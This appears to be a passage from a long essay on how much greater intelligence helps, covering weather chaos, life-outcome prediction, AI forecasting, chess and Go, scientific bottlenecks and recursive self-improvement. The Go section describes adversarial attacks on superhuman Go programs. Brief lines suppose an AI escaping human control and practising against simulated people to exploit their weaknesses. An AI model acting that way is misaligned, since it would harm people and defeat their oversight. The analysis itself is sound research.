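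Jones thinks intelligent people benefit those around them. They tend to save more, which pays for machines that other workers use, and he expects them to vote for better economic policies. They may also cooperate more. Jones reviewed prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. When the game was repeated, students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

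Another reason is that small differences in workers' reliability can greatly change the output of complex products. Suppose that a product takes ten steps and is worthless if any of them goes wrong. If workers get each step right 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the products work. If they get each step right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent work. A 4 percent increase in each worker's reliability therefore raises the team's output of working products by about half.

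The national data are much weaker than these examples. Many come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published average IQs for 185 countries in 2002 but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from other countries, usually neighbours. Some of their samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from the region and put it at about 82. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. International school tests use better samples, and their results also correlate with national wealth, so Jones's pattern doesn't depend entirely on Lynn and Vanhanen's data.

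Better data still wouldn't show whether higher test scores make countries richer. Rich countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which raise scores. American scores rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Institutions also affect wealth. North and South Korea had the same culture and much the same population until 1945, but South Koreans are now many times richer.

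Migration shows how much surroundings matter. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can often earn several times as much without becoming any more intelligent. Jones can attribute the gain to more intelligent colleagues and voters, while his critics can attribute it to better courts, roads and companies. The experiments make some spillovers plausible, but they don't show that spillovers explain most of the gap between countries.

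### The narrow range of human minds

Nearly all the people in these studies have IQs between 55 and 145. They also have similar bodies and lifespans, and most live under laws that let them own property, sign contracts and stand for office. Even the whole of humanity covers only a restricted range of possible minds, just as the players in a professional basketball league cover only a restricted range of people.

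A weak correlation between intelligence and success among people can make intelligence look less important than it is. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of success, and that luck, family and everything else contribute the remaining variance of 0.91. The correlation among people is then 0.3. In a population of people and machines whose abilities were spread three times as widely, with everything else varying as much as before, ability would contribute a variance of (0.3 × 3)² = 0.81, or 47 percent of the total, and the correlation would be 0.69. Each step in ability would still add the same amount of success, so a weak correlation among people is no reason to think that a much larger difference in ability would matter little.

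But the calculation assumes that every further step helps as much as the last, and nobody knows whether that holds beyond the human range. It also assumes that everything else stays the same. A machine can't inherit property or stand for parliament, and it may find it harder than a person to win the trust and authority that much power depends on. But unlike a person, it can be copied thousands of times.

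Much of the success in these studies is also relative. A company would still have one chief executive if every candidate gained 15 IQ points. We therefore can't use correlations with pay and rank to estimate how much more a society would discover or produce if all its members became more intelligent.

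## What better prediction and planning gain, and where they stop

Forecasts and games give more direct evidence of what better thinking achieves than pay or rank does, because anyone can check a forecast and both players in a game start from equal positions.

### Chaos makes long forecasts expensive

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a meteorologist's map of today's temperatures is off by a quarter of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is off by eight degrees. The error reaches eight degrees after five doublings, so her forecast is useful for ten days.

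If her instruments were a thousand times more precise, the error would need ten more doublings to reach eight degrees, because a thousand is about 2^10. At two days each, those doublings would give her twenty more days. In general, if errors double every *T* days, a starting map *k* times more precise adds *T* × log₂ *k* days. The next thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. To add a year, she would have to shrink the starting error by a factor of about 10^55, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

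A more intelligent forecaster could write better equations for how the air moves, or work out a more accurate map from the same instruments. Both would help, but doubling the map's accuracy adds only two days to the forecast.

### Why there may be a fixed limit

The calculation assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but in the atmosphere small things change faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm an hour or so, and a storm system several days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts however good the instruments are.

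*Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* sets out his reasoning for turbulent fluids. An error in the small eddies first spoils the forecast for eddies twice their size, then for eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest. Each step takes about as long as an eddy of that size needs to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, this time shrinks by a factor of about 0.63 whenever the size halves. If the last step takes five days, the one before it takes 3.2 days, the one before that 2.0, and the total is

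5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum stays finite however many steps we include. A forecaster who measured only the four largest sizes perfectly could forecast about 11.4 days ahead. Also measuring every smaller swirl of air perfectly would add only about two days.

The largest weather systems don't follow this theory closely, so the sum illustrates the argument but doesn't prove a two-week limit. If eddies of all sizes took equally long to turn over, the sum would grow forever and there would be no fixed limit. *Predictability*, a review of the subject, points out that the largest parts of a fluid can be forecast far ahead even when errors grow very rapidly in the smallest parts.

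### What machine-learning weather models show

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Vonich and Hakim challenged that limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting data to reduce the error. They then made a small change in that direction and repeated the process many times.

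They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the error of the ten-day forecast by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and slightly better than chance for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. The adjusted data may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same data to another program, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. In a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting data, and the forecasts improved about as much. An improved forecast therefore doesn't show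 whether the data or the program was at fault.

Programs of this kind also seem to lack the process thought to cause the two-week limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models (the "butterfly effect") but grow slowly in the AI models they tested. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four other AI models.

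Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to the training data, which leave out small and fast changes. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well. Those trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. Its version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its version with one-hour steps for only 2.0. Apparently the successful models learn the average effect of small eddies on large ones without tracking the small ones.

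Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought, since their adjusted forecasts matched the real weather for weeks. That is possible, but someone who already knows the outcome can also find starting data whose errors happen to cancel the program's. It is uncertain whether physics imposes the two-week limit, but for now the limit still holds for forecasters, who don't know the outcome in advance.

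Forecasters can do better beyond two weeks by predicting only the slowly changing features of the weather. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, built a program to do this. It performed about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer can't learn from it whether it will rain on a particular day next month, but might learn that the month will be unusually dry.

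### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 experiment that tested how well researchers can predict what happens to people. In it, 160 teams received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. For half the families, the teams also learned six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

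The organisers scored predictions by *R*², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

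Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes rather than six, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the typical advantage over a formula with a single variable was 0.01. The models predicted some outcomes fairly well, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53), but these change slowly or had been measured before.

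To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts. *Learning error* arises because the forecaster has misjudged the average outcome for people with a given set of recorded facts. *Irreducible error* arises because people with identical recorded facts still turn out differently. Written as expected squared errors, the two parts simply add up:

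total error = irreducible error + learning error

Better methods can reduce only the second part. One boy, whom Lundberg and colleagues call Charles, went to school online. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. That term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games during lessons. His mother found out and ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the researchers had collected their data, and she later dropped out of school. No forecaster, however intelligent, could have predicted these events from the children's records at age nine.

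We don't know how much of the error was of this kind. The teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families to learn from, so larger samples might have helped. Cantrell and colleagues also didn't test some of the newest AI methods. But Charles's mother learned what she needed by going downstairs, and a forecaster who can gather new information has an easier task than one who must work from an old survey.

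### What reasoning can't supply

Irreducible error limits predictions about the future, but missing data can also make facts about the present impossible to determine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* uses this problem to question how much a superintelligence could achieve.

Suppose a pollster calls a large sample of voters, 60 percent of them answer, and half of those support a candidate. Her support in the whole sample is then between 30 percent, if none of the people who didn't answer support her, and 70 percent, if they all do. Calling ten times as many people doesn't narrow this range if 40 percent still don't answer. In many American election polls fewer than 2 percent respond, so the same calculation gives a range of about 1 to 99 percent.

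The pollster can narrow the range with an assumption. If the views of the silent voters differ from those of the others by at most 10 percentage points, support in the 2 percent case must lie between about 40 and 60 percent. But she can't tell from the answers she has collected whether the assumption is true. The same problem affects medicine. We can't observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another, and even in a randomised trial some people drop out or don't take their pills.

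If two states of the world would have produced exactly the same data, it is mathematically impossible for any mind to work out from those data alone which one is real. Machines may still do better than people at such problems, though *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* expects that current designs will not. Polls with tiny response rates usually come within a few points of the result, because pollsters know a lot about who tends not to answer. A more intelligent system might choose better assumptions, or notice that some other record contains the missing answers. It might also see which new observation or experiment would settle the question, but someone would then have to carry it out.

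### AI forecasters against expert people

The questions that governments and investors ask, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June, fall between the weather and a child's school grades in how predictable they are. People differ measurably in how well they forecast the answers. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a small group of "superforecasters" did better than others year after year. He had earlier found that experts' political forecasts approached chance about five years ahead, so there is also a limit to how far ahead this skill works.

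ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts of AI models and superforecasters on events that have not yet happened, so the models can't have read the answers. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model. Several models already scored better than the median member of the public.

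To illustrate the gap, a forecaster who gives every answer with the same confidence, and is right as often as she claims, would score 0.081 if she were right 91 percent of the time and 0.101 if she were right 89 percent of the time. The models were catching up, and a straight line through their scores, extended forward, reached the superforecasters' score in late 2026.

Results from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus were similar. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament with several hundred entrants, most of them human. Models have improved a lot since, so these results are best treated as a minimum for current systems. We can infer little from them about how much further a machine could go, because nobody knows the best possible Brier score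 on such questions. If the superforecasters' remaining error is mostly irreducible, even a vastly more intelligent system would score only slightly better than they do.

### What a lead in skill is worth

Games show what better planning gains when both sides can see everything on the board. Chess players have ratings on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the expected score per game (1 for a win and ½ for a draw) is

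1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the Elo rating system, two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, a lead of 800 raises it to 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 raises it to 0.999. A player's rating can therefore keep rising long after the player has almost nothing left to gain against a given opponent.

Chess programs can gain rating points by calculating further ahead, but each further step takes more computation. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, and even a program with good methods for skipping hopeless lines has to examine roughly six times as many positions for each additional move by either player. In 1982 Ken Thompson matched versions of his program Belle that looked different distances ahead. Going from four moves to five added more than 300 points, but going from eight to nine added only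 about 120. The gains also shrink for modern programs. Doubling their thinking time adds something like 100 points in very fast games and perhaps half that in slow ones, where most games between good programs end in draws.

These are large gains for an activity where computing power has grown exponentially for decades. Search had an even larger effect in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of about 3,055 when its neural network picked the most promising move immediately, and 5,185 when it could explore the consequences for a few seconds first. Both versions used the same network, so the whole difference came from planning. By Elo's formula, the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with it.

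### When there is nothing left to gain

Noughts and crosses is at the other extreme. Any attentive ten-year-old can learn to play it perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence would do no better against that child than another child who had learned to play perfectly.

More complicated games can also reach this point. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in English draughts leads to a draw, after running computers on the problem for much of 18 years. Chess is too large for such a proof, but the best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side. A big increase in computing power may change very few results between these programs. They still win nearly every game against people, because human play is still far from perfect.

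### How much skill can replace a missing piece

Equal starting positions are rare outside games, so it is useful to know how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Chess players have tested this by playing against programs that start with fewer pieces.

A chess program can beat even the best players after giving them a small handicap. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, by 2½ to 1½ in four games with handicaps such as a missing pawn. Removing a knight made far more difference. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in six games that it started without a knight. A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points. Smerdon was rated about 2,500, so Komodo without its knight played like someone rated about 2,200. With all its pieces, it was rated around 3,400 on lists for computer programs. Those lists don't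 match the human scale exactly, and six games are few, but losing the knight seems to have lowered Komodo's rating by over a thousand points.

Programs have since learned to play such positions better. Versions of Leela Chess Zero that practised with missing pieces have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Strong players have lost fast games when the program started without a rook, and many club players lose even when it has no queen. The program does better if it avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated, because this gives a hurried opponent many chances to go wrong, though people do much better when they have time to think.

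A chess program playing without its queen would lose to an opponent who made no serious mistakes, however skilled the program was. How large a handicap skill can overcome depends on the opponent's mistakes, so a plan that fails against a careful grandmaster may work against a tired one. Some handicaps are too large to overcome even against a weak player, since a lone king can't beat anyone who knows how to checkmate it. Political conflict has more ways to win than chess, including changing who is on which side, so we can't infer from these matches what handicap a machine could overcome there.

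### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

A player can be far better than people on average and still lose to a trick. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in the ordinary sense.

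The best-known trick for beating KataGo is to get it to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to rescue it. A human player of moderate strength would usually see the danger. The trick also works against other superhuman programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without computer help during play.

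Knowing about the weakness hasn't been enough to remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained a program on positions people constructed to show the trick, trained it against a series of new attackers, and changed the neural network's design. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring.

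This gives some hope that people could outwit a more capable machine, but the attackers relied on playing a great many games against a copy of KataGo to find the trick. People might do the same with an AI system they possess and can test, but hardly with one that has escaped their control. A machine could also use the method against people, by practising against a good simulation of a person until it found a weakness that no human rival had noticed.

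### How much room a task leaves

In all these cases, we can divide the gap between present results and perfect ones into two parts, much as Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of a prediction. The first part is the difference between what someone does now and the best anyone could do with the same information and options, and more intelligence can close it. Closing the second part would take information that nobody has or moves that nobody can make, so more intelligence alone can't reduce it.

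The returns to intelligence therefore vary widely between tasks. They are zero for a competent player of noughts and crosses, and high for a person who wants to play chess as well as a computer. Someone predicting grades from the Fragile Families survey could probably gain only a little, while decades of better models and instruments have lengthened weather forecasts. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, say that it would not be omnipotent. Because the returns vary so much, it is risky to infer a machine's prospects in one field from its score in another, whether that score is high or low.

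Small improvements can still be worth a lot if someone can use them often. A trader who makes 10,000 equal, independent bets at even odds, with a 51 percent chance of winning each, has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead at the end. A machine that forecasts a thousand markets slightly better than its rivals could make a lot of money, even if many of its forecasts were wrong.

Control can extend further than prediction. A driver can't predict the traffic twenty minutes ahead, but she can reach the airport because she watches the road and corrects her course every few seconds. In the earlier example of chaos, errors double every two days, which ruins a forecast for next month but hardly matters to someone who can look again each morning and change the plan. A planner can also choose plans that work in many possible futures, as a chess player does by bringing the king to safety before knowing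 where the attack will come from. But the driver needs a steering wheel as well as a view of the road, and a system that can neither observe the results of its actions nor correct them has to depend on its first forecast.

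## How far thinking can replace experiment in science and invention

Scientists correct wrong ideas by running experiments, but they may wait months for the results. If machines come to think much faster than people, waiting for experiments will take up a growing share of research time, so it matters how much of that waiting better thinking can avoid.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a chemist takes ten months to develop a new glue. She spends five months reading, calculating and planning, and the other five waiting for samples to set. A machine that did her thinking ten times faster would cut the first five months to half a month, so the project would take 5.5 months. In general,

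speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the time spent thinking and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1.8. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the chemist would finish only twice as fast, because five months of waiting would remain. If thinking took up 90 percent of the project, the limit would be 10.

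The waiting time is fixed in the formula, but a better chemist might also need fewer rounds of testing. If she needed only a fifth as many, the waiting would shrink from five months to one. With instant thinking, the project would be ten times as fast instead of twice as fast. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about this reduction in testing.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

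An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking the same question about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

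He lists five factors that could hold it back. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at the same rate however intelligent the researcher is. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People also impose constraints through their laws, their habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

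Amodei thinks most of these limits weaken with time. An intelligent system might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals, or help physicists build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. He expects intelligent systems to face severe bottlenecks at first and gradually find ways around them. This seems plausible, but he gives no general estimate of how long it would take.

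### Luuk's model of search

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on the question. Hendrik Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, imagines an agent with a pool of hypotheses to test. A fraction *r* of them are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to progress. With probability β the agent recognises the best hypothesis and tests it. Otherwise it picks one at random, which turns out to be productive with probability *r*. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

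β + (1 − β)*r*

In this model β is the agent's intelligence, and a test takes the same time whoever runs it.

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of picking a productive one, and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the superintelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, and the advantage falls to 1.7 because even random picks often succeed. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer and random picks help less, approaching an upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

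The ceiling of 9 depends only on the two values of β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90.

Luuk also simulated a harder problem, in which the agent must confirm some hypotheses before it can test others, and nine in ten hypotheses are worthless. A test took 1 unit of time in a digital domain, such as software, and 100 units in a physical one. The superintelligent agent finished in 10.5 units on average in the digital domain and 979 in the physical one, while the ordinary agent needed 90 and 8,753. The superintelligent agent was therefore about as many times faster in the digital domain (8.6) as in the physical one (8.9). But even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units in the physical domain, about ten times as long as the ordinary agent needed in the digital one.

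For this perfect chooser, the physical domain was about 95 times slower than the digital one, which largely reflects Luuk's assumption that physical tests were 100 times slower. His simulation of official approvals is more informative. He made ten important digital tests take 20 times as long, as if someone had to authorise them. This slowed the ordinary agent by a factor of 1.6 and the superintelligent one by a factor of 4.9, so the superintelligent agent went from being 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast. The bottleneck formula explains why the superintelligent agent slowed down more. It wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so it spent most of its time waiting for approval.

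### Better tests and better guesses

Agents in this model can choose what to test but can't invent a better test, which is part of the reason the model limits the speedup to 9 times. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory that tests the samples one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If it instead mixes a drop from each of 500 samples and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the virus. It can keep halving the remaining samples this way and find the virus in ten tests, because 2^10 is slightly more than 1,000. Each test takes as long as before, but the search is about 50 times faster.

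Luuk argues that richer tests would add little, because his perfect agent already wastes almost no tests. But that agent can somehow tell which hypothesis is best before testing any of them, while a real system would need well-designed tests to find out. He also points out that scientists must run experiments to validate every new method. However, they only have to validate a method once, and it then saves time on every later test. He acknowledges that his model leaves this out.

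But a clever design doesn't always exist. Mixing blood samples works because a test can still detect one infected drop among 500. A doctor can't give a patient 500 drugs at once to find out whether the cure is among them.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises a more general doubt about reasoning in the real world. Real-world variables affect one another, so the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly for any computer we could build to evaluate them all. Fifty yes-or-no variables already have about 10^15 combinations, and a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only ten more variables. Reasoning therefore has steeply diminishing returns if it means checking every possibility.

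But engineers rarely check every possibility. Someone adjusting a machine with seven switches faces 128 combinations, yet eight well-chosen trials are enough to estimate what each switch does if the switches hardly affect one another. Aircraft designers also use simulation to try out thousands of wing shapes, and build only the most promising. Both methods depend on prior knowledge, either that interactions are weak or that the equations for airflow are accurate. No such equations exist for a new organism, and Genewein and colleagues accept that nobody can simulate one precisely for long. So Heylighen's argument is much stronger for unfamiliar systems whose parts interact strongly than for well-understood ones.

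It is harder to say how far reasoning can go from what is already known. Luuk argues that Archimedes, however brilliant he was, could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebra, calculus and centuries of measurements. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about a language model trained only on science from before Newton. Both examples are hypothetical. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Physicists have sometimes done this. They predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964, but nobody could be sure it existed until experiments detected it in 2012.

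### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, so AI should help them more than most other scientists. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it. On 6 October the company published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

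Checking the results is taking much longer. The most reliable method is to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. About 42 percent of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign in one invalidated its argument and also affected the other two. The company revised 14 more.

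Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence of reliability, because experts had barely begun to read the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because outsiders can't otherwise judge which kinds of problem the model is good at.

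Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the statement proved is the one the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so there may be two different proofs. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it.

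In August OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting relied on ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A result that combines known ideas can still be correct and valuable, but it is partly a product of knowledge, since few people could have read as much of the literature as the model had.

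Machine thinking has replaced nearly all the human labour of finding and verifying the proofs that Lean has checked. For proofs that Lean has not checked, the slowest step is now reading them rather than finding them. Neither kind of proof changes anything outside mathematics until someone uses it to build something.

### Biology and clinical trials

AI's best-known success in biology is AlphaFold. Working out the shape of a single protein used to take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes, and Google DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Thinking has largely replaced experiment for this task, but only because AlphaFold could learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades.

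Amodei expects much more. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten or more times the current rate. He observes that a few people make several of these discoveries each, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also notes that biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Because many such discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue them at the same time.

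This evidence is suggestive but weak. Scientists who have made one great discovery also attract more money and better students, which helps them make another. Someone could have made the CRISPR discovery earlier, but a more intelligent person might not have known where to look. Bacteria have many other odd features that biologists could have spent 25 years studying without finding anything useful.

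Drugs also need testing in people. According to Luuk, making a new molecule typically takes days to weeks, testing whether it is poisonous takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. So far AI seems to have improved the early stages most. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed drug candidates that companies had discovered with AI. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the 10 that had completed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 had succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small and predate the latest models, but AI seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would help patients.

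The COVID-19 vaccines show that faster design can save very little time. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Eleven months was still very quick, since a new vaccine often takes ten years. Companies overlapped the stages of testing, governments paid for production before the results were in, and the virus was so common that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on money and rules, which people can change, as well as on how fast the body responds.

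Faster discovery also increases the number of new drugs more than it shortens the wait for each one. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If discovery became ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 6.4. But the same researchers could deliver ten times as many candidates each year. If there were enough hospitals and volunteers to test them all, patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs.

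### Software

Programmers can often test their work in seconds, so software should come closer to mathematics than to medicine. Genewein and colleagues cite the case of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, where AI helped translate 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translation suits AI especially well because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do.

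Most software has no such model to copy. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Before a release, someone also has to decide what the program should do, review the code and fix what goes wrong.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of *p*, coding's share of the work behind a release. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 percent) and releases became 1.3 times as frequent. Then *p* is about 0.36, and even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. The true share may be quite different, because 180 percent is the largest increase in activity rather than a typical one, and some of the extra code may have been useless. The 56 percent limit would also rise if AI took over reviewing and planning.

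### Research that speeds itself up

AI research consists largely of writing software and running it, so AI can help produce better AI. The improved system can then speed up the next round of research, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Some people expect this to cause an intelligence explosion.

Others expect progress to slow because ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. They found that research productivity was falling in other fields too.

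Both effects can occur at once, and the stronger one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose that each step of improvement in AI doubles the speed of research, but the next step takes *k* times as much work. Each step then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. If *k* is 3 and the first step takes 12 months, the following steps take 18, 27 and 40 months, so progress slows down. If *k* is 1.5, they take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, so progress speeds up. In that case, any number of further steps would take no more than 36 months in total, though in practice something else would stop the process first.

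The history of chips offers tentative support for acceleration. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the last, which would make *k* about 1.15. But this calculation leaves out the increasingly expensive factories and equipment that chip makers also relied on. It's also uncertain whether AI research has a similar *k*, or whether a system twice as good would double the speed of that research.

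Genewein and colleagues think that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may be only a minor obstacle for AI. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes many years, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within weeks by installing more chips, or within hours by taking chips from other work. They admit that this would increase only the amount of thinking. The copies would still have to run experiments, often by training new models on those same chips, and factories would still have to make better chips.

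Such waiting would prevent an explosion but not necessarily rapid progress. Suppose every step in the example with *k* = 1.5 also requires three months of experiments that nobody can shorten. The steps would then take 15, 12 and 9.75 months, gradually approaching three months each. Research would eventually double in speed about every three months, or become about 16 times as fast each year, for as long as the pattern held. Whether intelligence could shorten the experiments matters as much here as it does for glue or drugs. AI researchers already test many ideas on small models before they train a large one, although what works at a small scale sometimes fails at a large one.

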